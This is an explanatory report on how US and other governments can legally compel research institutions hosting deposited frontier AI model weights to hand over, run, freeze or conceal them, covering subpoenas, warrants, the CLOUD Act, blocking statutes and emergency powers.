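# Government legal compulsion over frontier model weights held by a research host

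## What a weight deposit is and what a government can do to it

A weight deposit is a copy of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer places with an outside institution so that independent researchers can study it. The developer still owns the copy, but the government of the country where the institution is located may have the legal power to demand it, use it, freeze it or stop it at the border. Few people have practical experience of such deposits, and much of the relevant law is older than the technology.

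The developer deposits the model's weights, which are the final values of billions of numbers that software adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with enough computing power can run their own copy of a model from its weights, as the law professor Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The weights and the architecture, which determines how the numbers combine, together make up the whole working model, according to a footnote in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

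Some developers publish their weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot does with its Kimi models. Users can run these models on their own hardware, modify them and remove their safety limits. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most advanced models closed, meaning they do not publish the weights and customers can use the models only through the company's website or programming interface. Deposits matter for these closed models, since anyone can download and study published weights without special permission.

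### Why researchers want more than a chat window

Most outsiders who test a closed model send it questions and read the answers, much as a customer would. This is called black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. With white-box access, researchers can also read activations, the intermediate values the model computes while it handles a question, and gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if each weight changed slightly. They can fine-tune the model too, which means training it further on their own data.

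The difference matters because developers train models to decline dangerous requests and put filters around them, so a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or has it but doesn't show it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors with access to a model's internals can mount stronger attacks and interpret the model more thoroughly. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) worry most about false negatives, in which tests miss a dangerous capability. They also complain that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they want researchers to keep access to a model after newer versions replace it so that experiments remain repeatable.

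None of this strictly requires a deposit. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and build an interface that exposes some of the internals, or it can bring the researchers in. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to the model architecture, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

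A deposit would not have solved that problem. METR was studying how much AI speeds up the company's own research, and much of the evidence for that is in company records, not in the weights. A deposit provides only a fixed copy of the weights, on machines the developer does not operate, which can remain available after the developer loses interest in the model. But it may also give a second government legal power over the weights, which does not happen when an evaluator works in the developer's offices.

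### Who owns the copy, who holds it and who visits

The developer owns the deposited copy and licenses its use. The host, the institution that agrees to keep the copy, stores the files and runs the model. Researchers work on the host's premises or connect remotely, without taking the weights away. The Bau Lab, an academic group, has sketched a remote service for a model with one trillion parameters (a parameter is, roughly, one weight). Researchers write code, the service inserts it into the model's computation, and many users share one running copy. A researcher could read or change the model's intermediate values, called activations, while the files stay where they are.

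These roles can split further if a university rents its machines from a cloud company, since the university then signs the agreement while the company stores the files. Owning the weights protects the developer less than it might expect, because an official with a valid order will go to whoever can produce the files.

The host state is the country where the copy is stored, and the home state is the country whose law governs the developer as a company. If a Californian developer places a copy with a university in Zurich, Switzerland is the host state and the United States is the home state. Each government may have grounds to give orders about the same files, and those orders can conflict. For example, the US government might order the developer to have the copy deleted after a Swiss court has ordered the university to preserve it.

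Deposits of closed frontier weights with outside hosts are still rare. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, opened a service in May 2026 that runs AI models for scientists, but the large language models listed in *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) come from the Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS families, whose weights are public. The nearest case with a closed model is OpenAI's o3, which Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says runs on its classified supercomputer for national security research. Other arrangements may exist under confidentiality agreements.

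There is also little guidance. The London defence think tank RUSI (2026) has written a framework for secure third-party access to closed frontier models. It covers access by evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not by government regulators and law enforcement, the parties most likely to present a court order.

### Why weights are unlike other property on loan

Museums lend paintings abroad, and a foreign court occasionally seizes one. The owner notices at once because the painting does not come home. If the owner sues and wins, the court can order the painting's return, which largely undoes the harm.

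Weights don't fit any part of that pattern. An official who copies them leaves the original in place, so the host's researchers can keep working without noticing. The developer still has its model but has lost control over who else has it. A court can do little to restore the earlier position, because even if it orders an agency to delete its copy, the developer has no reliable way to check that every duplicate and backup has gone.

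Copying is also quick. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and the developer stores each as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. (Developers of the leading closed models seldom disclose their size, so the trillion is an illustration.) The weights then fill 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes, which fits on an external drive from an ordinary electronics shop. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. A network line rated at 10 gigabits per second carries 10 billion bits each second, so the transfer takes

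16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. Real transfers seldom reach the rated speed, and at half of it the job takes 53 minutes. On a 100-gigabit line at full speed it takes under three minutes. A developer that learns of a demand when the copying starts will probably not get a lawyer in front of a judge before it ends.

The recipient still needs computers to run the model. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can just hold the 2 terabytes of weights, and a working system needs some more. A government can rent such machines by the hour, so this requirement will not stop it, though it might stop a hobbyist.

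An agency can also copy other confidential property, such as a chemical formula or a chip design, but it then needs a plant and skilled staff to make anything from it, whereas weights with their architecture are already the finished product. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a lawyer could call advanced chips scarce materials, but that this argument fails for weights, which are software that people can copy and distribute at will. Statutes that let a government ration scarce goods may therefore apply poorly to weights, but a developer cannot assume that this works in its favour.

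### Five things a state can order

A compelled demand is a legally binding order about the weights. A government can order a host or developer to produce a copy, run or alter the model for the state, freeze the copy, prevent its transfer or return, or keep the order secret. One document may contain several of these demands, which differ considerably in the burden they impose.

An order to produce a copy does the most lasting damage to the developer. Weights are the product of the entire investment in a model, and they contain many of its safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary who obtained them could strip out the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. That warning concerns thieves. A police force or ministry may have no such plan, but its copy gives thieves another target, protected by security the developer did not choose. The order might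 not disrupt research at the host immediately, but research suffers later when the developer declines to make another deposit, or when researchers learn that the agency also took their fine-tuned versions and their notes on which questions draw out dangerous answers.

The state may prefer to leave the weights where they are and have the host's staff run the model for it, or retrain the model to drop a refusal. The model then does work that the developer's terms forbid. Anthropic has faced similar pressure directly, with no host involved. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe a dispute in early 2026 in which the company wanted its contract with the US Defense Department to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a later court complaint, described a threat to use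 the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial support for national defence. For researchers at a host, state work would take up scarce machine time. Retraining would be worse for them, because results from the altered model would not apply to the one the developer released, and the host would need a clean copy to continue.

A freeze requires the host to keep its copy of the weights unchanged, perhaps as evidence in an investigation. Researchers can keep working with a duplicate if the order only requires the host to preserve the files, but if it also bars use, the project stops, possibly for as long as the case lasts. Either way, the developer can no longer end the deposit on the agreed date or have the host delete a version that has turned out to be dangerous.

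The developer's home state can forbid it to send weights abroad or give foreigners access to them, as the US Commerce Department did for 18 days in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The host state can forbid the copy to leave. The developer still has the original and can operate without the copy, so a ban on return mainly stops it from closing the deposit or moving it somewhere safer. Researchers lose more, since restrictions on movement can shut out foreign members of a team or prevent the deposit altogether.

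Sometimes a government gets the same result without an order. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their newest models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic appears to have complied. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the practice is not uniform. Still, a developer with government contracts to protect may treat a request much like an order.

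Secrecy makes the other orders worse. A non-disclosure order forbids the recipient of a demand from telling anyone about it. If a host must secretly produce a copy of the weights, the developer cannot contest the demand. Because the original stays in place, nothing is missing to alert the developer, which may keep sending newer models to the same host. Researchers who do not know that an agency has searched the host's machines cannot judge whether to keep sensitive findings on them.

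A government can lift a freeze or a transfer ban, and the research then resumes after a delay. Once a host has been made to hand over a copy of the weights, the government cannot convincingly undo that, so a developer comparing hosts has reason to treat the power to demand a copy as more important than the others.

### An order is not a theft

Much of the published work on protecting weights deals with theft. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls against organised cybercrime and against insiders, meaning staff who abuse their access. A host needs such controls, but they don't protect the weights from a valid legal order, because the host itself must then provide access. Its own administrator logs in with proper credentials and copies the weights, which sets off no alarm because it breaks no rule.

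Theft and a lawful order also differ legally. After a theft, the developer can call the police and sue the thief, and perhaps the host for carelessness. After a lawful order, the police may hold the copy, and the host will answer any complaint by saying it had to obey. The host can challenge the order in court or ask for a narrower one, but if it loses, refusing to comply can bring fines or, in some places, prison for the people responsible. The distinction depends on legal authority, regardless of who wants the weights. If an intelligence service breaks into a foreign host's network, the host is dealing with a theft, and its security measures are the right defence.

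Once weights leave the builder's data centre, the builder has no technical way to enforce a contract's terms, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). Engineers are working on encryption schemes that would at least partly change this by leaving the host with files it cannot read on its own.

### The order of the work

Anyone planning a deposit, as developer or as host, does best to take the decisions in sequence, since each depends on the one before.

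1. Find out which governments can reach the copy. The home state and the host state are the obvious candidates, but a cloud supplier or a parent company may add another.
2. Learn what each of those governments can demand, from whom, and whether it can impose silence.
3. Choose the host. A university with excellent machines may sit in a country with broad secret powers, and a planner who picks the university first will discover this late.
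4. Write the agreement, including what the host must do on the day an order arrives.
5. Limit what the host is able to hand over, because a host that has lost its challenge in court will have to hand over whatever it can.

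## Finding which governments can reach a deposit

A government can reach a deposit when its courts have power over someone who can produce the files, even if that person lives far from the machines. The Canadian law firm BLG (2026) gives similar advice about ordinary data, saying that corporate structure and day-to-day operation, as well as the country of storage, affect which foreign governments can lawfully access it.

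A court can therefore reach the weights only if it has authority (personal jurisdiction) over a person or company that can obtain them. A planner can identify most of the candidate governments with five questions, ideally before anyone signs anything.

1. Where does each copy sit? Count backups, fine-tuned versions and duplicates on test machines, since one backup in another country brings in that country's police.
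2. Where did the host incorporate, and who owns it? Follow the ownership up to the last parent.
3. Where do the administrators and key holders live? Anyone who can log in or decrypt the files from home can receive an order at home.
4. Who supplies the cloud? If the host rents machines, ask about the supplier and its parent as well.
5. What is the developer's nationality, and where does it have offices or customers?

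Each country stays on the resulting list until somebody can explain why it should come off. Having customers in a country may alone be enough to put it on the list. Bennett Jones' *Ontario Court Of Appeal Confirms Jurisdiction Over OpenAI* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which Canadian media companies accuse OpenAI of copying their work to train its models. The Ontario courts accepted jurisdiction although OpenAI has no physical presence in the province, citing its Ontario contracts, Canadian trademarks and advertising, among other things. The ruling did not concern weights, but a court with jurisdiction over a party can usually order it to disclose evidence.

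The answers also go out of date. A larger company may buy the host, or an administrator may start working from another country, so the host should go through the questions again every year or so.

### Possession, custody or control

American courts decide whether someone must produce something by asking whether it is in that person's possession, custody or control, wherever it is. Most disputes are about control, since a university with the files on its own disks has both possession and custody.

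Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues*, plot control on a graph with two axes. One axis measures legal control, the right to obtain the evidence, and the other measures day-to-day control, the practical ability to get it. They conclude from the case law that complete control on either axis will most likely be enough to require someone to produce the evidence. Someone with a middling amount of both may also have to produce it. The graph is only an aid to reading the cases, because judges do not calculate percentages.

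In a deposit, different people hold legal control and day-to-day control. A developer that may recall its copy under the contract has legal control, even if none of its staff can log in. The host's system administrators have day-to-day control, though they don't own the file. A visiting researcher, who never touches the files, has very little of either and is a poor target for an order.

US courts applied this doctrine before cloud storage existed. In the early 1980s, a US grand jury investigating drug trafficking served a subpoena, an order to produce evidence, on the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia for records from the Canadian bank's branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank replied that foreign law prohibited disclosure. A court held it in contempt, and a federal appeals court upheld the contempt order after weighing the interests of the countries involved.

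The Marc Rich case is closer to the situation of a European host. Prosecutors reached Marc Rich, a Swiss commodities trading company, by serving a subpoena on its New York subsidiary. In 1983 an appeals court ruled that the test was whether the company controlled the records, not where they were located, and that Swiss law did not excuse it from producing them.

A research host would normally be a bystander, and courts tend to order less from bystanders. Marc Rich, by contrast, was itself under investigation for tax evasion, and part of the alleged scheme took place in the United States. Hemmings and colleagues cite a 1987 decision in which an appeals court declined to act against a bank that had tried in good faith to comply and that nobody had accused of wrongdoing. The US Justice Department also requires prosecutors to get written approval from its international office before they issue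 a subpoena of the Bank of Nova Scotia type, because foreign governments strongly object to these subpoenas.

### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013, US investigators obtained a warrant for the emails of a suspect in a drugs case. Microsoft stored the emails on a server in Ireland and refused to hand them over. The warrant was issued under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute on access to data held by communications companies, and Microsoft argued that the statute did not apply abroad. An appeals court agreed in July 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), no court had read the statute that way before, and some other providers then began refusing similar orders.

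The government took the case to the Supreme Court, but in March 2018, before the court ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), and the court dismissed the case as moot. The Act amended the older statute to require a provider to disclose communications and customer records in its possession, custody or control, regardless of whether they are "located within or outside of the United States" (govinfo, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*).

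The Justice Department says the Act only confirmed existing law, and Hemmings and colleagues largely agree, citing the bank cases. But French officials and companies have treated it as a threat to France's control over its own data. This dispute hardly matters when choosing a host, because on either view a US company must now produce what it controls, even if it is stored in Dublin or Zurich.

The Act does not expand US courts' power over foreign companies, so a foreign host with no American business may be beyond their reach. Whether a company has enough US business to be within reach depends on the facts, and the Justice Department looks for conduct that the company deliberately aimed at the United States. To get the contents of stored files, investigators normally need a warrant, which means convincing a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a specific crime.

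A provider that fears breaking foreign law has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or narrow the order, but only if the foreign government has a qualifying agreement with the United States, as PolicyRisk notes in its summary of the statute. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but Switzerland does not. Without one, the provider must rely on the court's general willingness to weigh foreign interests.

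Moving a deposit away from American companies does not remove it from the control test, because other countries apply a similar test. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its members, more than 60 countries by 2019, to have laws that let them order people in their territory to submit computer data that those people possess or control. The Justice Department lists Australia, Canada, France, Ireland and the United Kingdom among the countries that assert such a power over data stored abroad. Belgian courts have used this kind of power against Yahoo! and Skype.

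### Is a research host a provider to the public?

The CLOUD Act applies to two kinds of business. An electronic communication service lets its users send and receive messages. A remote computing service provides storage or processing, and only its definition includes the words "to the public".

A host that admits a few dozen vetted researchers under individual agreements probably does not serve the public. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois held that a company did not serve the public merely by letting an outside contractor use its internal email. A university computing centre that sells spare capacity to any firm that applies could be treated differently. A host that runs a messaging system for its researchers may also count as a communication service for those messages, but this is a weak basis for demanding the deposited weights.

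Even if the Act doesn't apply, a grand jury can send the host an ordinary subpoena for the weights. Marc Rich shows that courts enforced subpoenas for foreign records decades before the Act. The host may even be worse off, because a warrant requires probable cause, whereas a grand jury subpoena requires only that the material might reasonably be relevant to the investigation. But the host does get a chance to object in court before it complies.

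If the host rents its machines, the cloud supplier almost certainly serves the public. A government can then seek the deposit through a warrant against the supplier or a subpoena against the host, and the supplier may receive its warrant without the host or the developer knowing. The host should therefore ask what its supplier could read and what it would be willing to disclose.

### Two tests of "sovereign" storage

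Cloud companies sell "sovereign storage", which they promise will remain under the law of one country. That promise has been tested publicly twice, in a Canadian court and before a French parliamentary inquiry.

In April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice ordered OVHcloud, the largest French cloud company, and its Canadian subsidiary to give the Canadian federal police subscriber details and metadata linked to four internet addresses. The police did not seek the contents of anyone's files. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. According to court documents described in heise online's *Canadian Court*, OVHcloud objected that the Canadian subsidiary had no technical access to the parent's data and that French law forbade the parent to answer directly.

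In September 2025 the court upheld the order against both companies. It found that the subsidiary had possession or control because it could get the data preserved and had helped police in an earlier case involving a German server. It found that the French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because the group ran data centres there and its website described a single global business. That concept came from earlier Canadian cases, including one described by McCarthy Tétrault in which an Alberta judge ordered Facebook to provide details of an Instagram account, wherever it stored them.

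In privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on such demands criticizes the ruling. He notes that Craigslist, the company in the leading precedent, had already said it would obey a Canadian order, while OVHcloud had refused from the start. He also argues that a subsidiary does not control its parent, and that passing on a request as a favour shows cooperation, not control. This seems right as company law, but OVHcloud still lost on it. A host with a foreign affiliate should therefore stop the affiliate from relaying police requests informally, because a court may treat that as proof of control.

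OVHcloud asked a higher Ontario court to review the ruling. In a statement of 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) said that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice, and that the companies would contest the charges. The courts have not settled the matter, and a judge might be more reluctant to order disclosure of a customer's most valuable file than of subscriber records. But a company that followed its own government's advice now faces prosecution in a friendly country.

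On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that data about French citizens would never go to US authorities without French consent. He said no, "I cannot guarantee" it, according to the translation published by All About Industries. ActuIA reports the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Microsoft also said that no European company had been affected, according to PPC Land. No order was involved, so the testimony is evidence of what US law allows but does not show that such a transfer has happened.

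A Canadian government paper, reported in Castanet's *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts*, concludes that a government keeps full legal control only if it runs the service itself or uses suppliers that operate entirely under its own jurisdiction. The law professor Michael Geist (2025) argues that this is difficult in Canada because small suppliers may avoid American ties but lack the resources to compete, while the larger ones have ties that leave them as exposed as US firms. Research hosts have the same problem, because a frontier model needs a great deal of hardware and the companies that rent it out tend to be international.

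### Laws that forbid a host to answer

Some countries try to keep foreign orders out with blocking statutes, which make it illegal to obey such orders. These laws usually still let a foreign government ask the local one for help under a treaty, and local authorities then collect the evidence.

The 1968 French statute prohibits people from giving foreign authorities economic, industrial or technical information for use as evidence, except through international agreements. The penalties reach six months in prison and a fine of €90,000. In the OVHcloud case, the French economy ministry wrote twice to say that direct disclosure would be illegal, and the justice ministry offered to speed up a treaty request. The Ontario judge accepted that the statute applied but gave it little weight because France rarely enforces it.

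Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it a crime to perform an official act for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission. This includes collecting evidence for a foreign prosecutor, and the penalty is up to three years in prison, or more in serious cases. In 2021 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld an asset manager's conviction under the article for giving client files to the US Justice Department. An administrator in Zurich would therefore have good reason to get legal advice before copying weights for an American grand jury. But the article covers acts in Switzerland, and it is much less clear that it applies to someone who copies the same file from abroad.

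Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the Union where this would conflict with EU or national law. A foreign order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement. Without one, a provider facing such a conflict may comply only if the foreign legal system meets certain conditions, such as requiring orders to be specific and allowing a court to review objections. The European Commission proposed changes to the Data Act in November 2025, so a planner should check the current text.

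Article 32 covers any non-personal data that a cloud provider holds in the Union. Weights seem to qualify, because the Act defines data as any digital representation of acts, facts or information. A lawyer could argue that weights are closer to software, since the Act elsewhere treats applications as "digital assets" and distinguishes them from data. The broad reading looks stronger, though no court appears to have ruled on it. Weights may also reproduce personal data from their training, in which case the EU's privacy regulation has its own rule against foreign orders.

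A bigger difficulty is that Article 32 binds only providers of data processing services, roughly those that offer scalable computing on demand over a network. A university that keeps one model for selected researchers may fall outside that definition, just as it may fall outside the CLOUD Act. Article 32 would then not protect it, but it could still face an ordinary American subpoena.

US courts have had a reply to blocking statutes since 1987. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court*, people injured when a French-built aircraft crashed in Iowa sued its makers and asked for documents. The companies pointed to the French statute. The Supreme Court held that such a law does not take away an American court's power to order production, even if obeying the order breaks the foreign law. Judges should instead weigh five things:

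- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how far refusal would harm important American interests, or production would harm those of the other country

*Aérospatiale* was a civil case, but courts apply a similar balancing test in criminal cases and often order production despite the conflict with foreign law. The Justice Department's manual cites a series of cases where banks had to hand over foreign records in violation of local law. A blocking statute gives the host an argument against production but not a right to refuse. The argument is stronger where the foreign state does prosecute violators, and the statute may persuade a prosecutor to use the treaty route.

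### A Zurich facility with an American owner

Suppose a French developer deposits a closed model at a facility in Zurich. The facility is a Swiss company wholly owned by a US university, whose staff in Boston administer the machines. Its marketing would probably mention Swiss law, but the US government may also be able to reach the weights through the university or its staff.

The file is stored in Zurich, so Switzerland goes on the list, and its authorities can act directly against the facility and its machines. If the nightly backup runs to a server in Boston, there is also a complete copy on US soil, and none of the arguments about foreign storage apply to that copy.

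Ownership lets the United States reach the deposit even without the backup. A prosecutor could subpoena the university at home without having to argue about jurisdiction. This is an easier case than Marc Rich, where the court had to reach a foreign parent through its American subsidiary, because here the parent is American and can direct its wholly owned company. The CLOUD Act probably doesn't apply, because the facility serves selected researchers, but the prosecutor doesn't need it.

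The administrators give the same government a separate way to reach the weights. Boston staff who can log in have day-to-day control of the weights and could copy them without involving anyone in Zurich, which weakens the protection of Article 271. If the university needed a Swiss employee to make the copy, it could tell the American judge that the order would force that employee to commit a crime in Switzerland.

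If the facility owns its hardware, no cloud provider exposes the deposit to another government. If it rents from Microsoft's Swiss data centres, the United States gets a third route to the deposit, through the CLOUD Act. Renting from OVHcloud would avoid that route but would let France reach the deposit and, if the Ontario ruling survives, perhaps Canada too.

France belongs on the list because the developer is French, though it has little need for the Zurich copy, since a French court can order the developer to produce the original in Paris. The court could also order the developer to recall or delete the deposit, if the contract gives the developer that right.

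The blocking laws offer the developer limited protection here. The EU Data Act covers data held in the Union, and Zurich is outside it. The French statute constrains the developer, but an American prosecutor would subpoena the university, whose Boston staff have little to fear from a French court. Some factors in the *Aérospatiale* balance would favor the developer, since the weights come from France and the United States has had a legal assistance treaty with Switzerland since 1977. But a request for one named file is very specific, which favors the prosecutor, and the university would have to argue the developer's case, possibly under an order that prevents it from telling the developer.

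So three governments can reach this deposit, and the American government can do so in at least two ways. Moving the administrators to Zurich would not end American reach, because the university would still own the company and could direct it. Selling the company to a Swiss foundation would not end American reach either, as long as the administrators in Boston kept their logins. The university would have to do both, and it would then be a customer of the facility with no more access than any other research group.

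## United States powers to demand weights or force their use

An American official who can reach a host, as a prosecutor could reach the Zurich facility through its owner in Boston, still needs a legal power that covers the specific demand. Congress wrote none of these powers with model weights in mind. Those used in criminal and intelligence investigations mostly let the government obtain copies. Emergency and defence statutes can also let it control who uses a model and on what terms. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use one of these, the Defense Production Act, against Anthropic.

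### Subpoenas

A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring federal criminal charges. The federal rules let its subpoenas demand data and objects as well as papers, which easily covers model weights. In practice, the prosecutor issues these subpoenas by filling in blank forms signed by the court clerk, and no judge reviews the demand first.

Most investigators will have little use for a model's weights. If someone used a model to plan a fraud, the evidence is in the log of that person's questions and the model's answers. The weights become evidence when the case is about the weights themselves, for example when a prosecutor suspects that a researcher smuggled out a copy.

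A host can usually tell the developer about a grand jury subpoena the same day, because the secrecy rules bind the jurors and the prosecutor but not the witness. Prosecutors may ask the host in a covering letter to keep the subpoena secret, but the host doesn't have to comply without a court order. They can get such an order against communications and cloud providers.

The host can ask a judge to cancel the subpoena as unreasonable or oppressive. This is difficult because *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991) requires the recipient to show that there is no reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation. The host has a better chance of narrowing the demand, perhaps by offering to let a government expert test the model on the host's machines. The government does not pay for the value of what it obtains.

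In a civil lawsuit, a lawyer for either side can sign a subpoena, and the government can do the same when it sues. Civil subpoenas are rarely secret, and the rules give confidential material more protection. The developer can object in its own name. A judge can cancel a demand for a trade secret or, if the side demanding it shows a substantial need, allow it on conditions. One condition is reasonable compensation for whoever received the subpoena, so the host might be paid and the developer might not. In software cases, judges often let the opposing experts read source code only on an isolated computer, an arrangement that would suit weights too.

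### Search warrants

A federal magistrate judge signs a search warrant once an investigator has shown probable cause, and the host does not have to be a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a 1971 police search of a student newspaper that was not suspected of wrongdoing. The police were looking for photographs of demonstrators who had attacked officers. Congress responded with a 1980 law that generally requires investigators to use a subpoena for material held for publication. Researchers' notes and drafts at a host may qualify for that protection, but the developer's weights probably do not.

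Agents with a warrant may copy whole storage devices and sort through them later off-site. If a host keeps several deposits on the same disks, the agents could take copies of models unrelated to the case. They give a copy of the warrant and a receipt to the host, not the developer, and a judge can let them delay that notice for up to 30 days, or longer.

The host cannot contest a warrant before the search, and the government does not pay the owner. Afterwards, the host or the developer can ask the court to return the property and restrict use of the copies.

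### Intelligence orders and national security letters

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set up a court that sits in secret to approve spying inside the United States. For a physical search, the Attorney General must approve the application and a judge of that court must sign the order. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target owns, uses or possesses the property. A state-owned foreign company might meet this test for a model it owns, but a private French developer would not meet it merely by being foreign. Agents who suspect a visiting researcher of working for a foreign intelligence service might still ask to search the systems the researcher uses.

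The order can require the host to help and to keep the order secret. The government pays the going rate for that help but nothing for the weights. The developer would probably never learn of the order unless a prosecution followed, so it would have no chance to object.

Section 702 of the same Act lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly authorise the collection of foreign intelligence from non-Americans abroad. The secret court approves the general procedures each year, not the individual targets. The government then sends secret directives to service providers, which can contest them before that court. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to cover other services with access to equipment that stores or carries communications. It exempted hotels and restaurants, among others, but not research hosts. But the programme is meant to collect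 its targets' communications, and a weights file is not obviously a communication. No public ruling has settled this. Congress renews section 702 for limited terms (two years in 2024), so a planner should check that it is in force.

Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act was the power best suited to demanding weights deposited with a research host. It let the FBI obtain an order for "any tangible things" relevant to certain investigations, but it lapsed in March 2020 except for investigations already under way. The older version that remains covers business records from carriers, hotels, vehicle rental firms and physical storage facilities, and a computing centre is none of these in the ordinary sense.

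The FBI probably cannot use a national security letter to demand weights. A senior FBI official can issue one without a judge's approval, but the version for communications companies covers only a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records. The Justice Department's legal office advised in 2008 that this list is complete. Other versions cover financial and credit records. If the host counts as a communications provider, the FBI could still use a letter to identify one of its researchers and could forbid the host to disclose the letter. The host can ask a court to review both the letter and the gag order.

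### The All Writs Act and Apple

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other orders. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the FBI had permission to record the numbers that suspected gamblers dialled but needed the company's help to install the recording device. The Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the company to help. It found that the company was closely enough connected to the matter because the suspects used its lines, that the work was minor and paid, and that the FBI had no other practical way to record the numbers.

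In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California relied on the All Writs Act to order Apple to write software that would disable the passcode protections on an iPhone. One of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino the previous December had used the phone, which belonged to his employer, the county. Apple refused, arguing that the government was forcing its engineers to weaken their own product. In March the government withdrew its request because someone else had unlocked the phone.

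In a separate case, a magistrate judge in New York had already refused to order Apple to help with a drug suspect's phone. He wrote that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). No appeals court ruled on either dispute, so the limits of the All Writs Act remain uncertain.

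An order to put a few hundred questions to a deposited model would be like the telephone case, because the host already runs the model for others, the task would take its staff a few hours, and the government could pay. An order to retrain the model would be much more like the California order against Apple. Either order would have to support some other lawful process, such as a warrant, and the host could object before complying. Apple was able to fight its order in public, but a court can seal such an order.

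### Emergency powers over foreign property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most US sanctions, applies once the president declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The Treasury's sanctions office then usually issues the orders. The Act covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest, if the property or the person holding it is under US jurisdiction. Weights that a French developer deposited at an American university would be covered. The Zurich copy might be covered too, because an American university controls it.

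The usual order is a freeze, under which the developer keeps title but the host may not run, move or return the weights without a Treasury licence. The statute also lets the president "direct and compel" the use of foreign property, which read literally would cover an order to run the model for the government. Courts may resist that reading, since the Supreme Court held in early 2026 that the same list of verbs does not include a power to impose tariffs.

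The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows confiscation only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or a foreign country has attacked it. The Act also exempts trade in information and informational materials, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights are information because they are a file of numbers. The government would reply that a model is a working tool, and that the exemption does not cover material subject to certain export controls.

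Sanctions are normally public. The owner can sue or ask the Treasury to lift them, but judges defer heavily to the president on sanctions and have generally held that a freeze does not entitle the owner to compensation.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. The president holds its powers and has delegated most of them to cabinet departments. Title I, the part that compels companies, lets an official put a priority rating on a purchase order, which the supplier must then fill ahead of its other customers' orders. Defence agencies do this routinely. Title I also lets the president require a capable company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, facilities and services on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires.

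The Act's definition of materials includes products and the technical information that goes with them, so the government can reasonably argue that weights count as materials. The government could also find a host's computers useful, even if it has no interest in the model on them.

A supplier can reject a rated order on certain grounds, but normally must do so within 15 working days. Deliberately disobeying an order can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Rozenshtein expects that a company that seriously disagreed would comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency order, which can come within days. A rated order is a purchase, so the government pays for it, but the money goes to the host if the order is placed with the host. An ordinary order is not secret, though a classified one would be.

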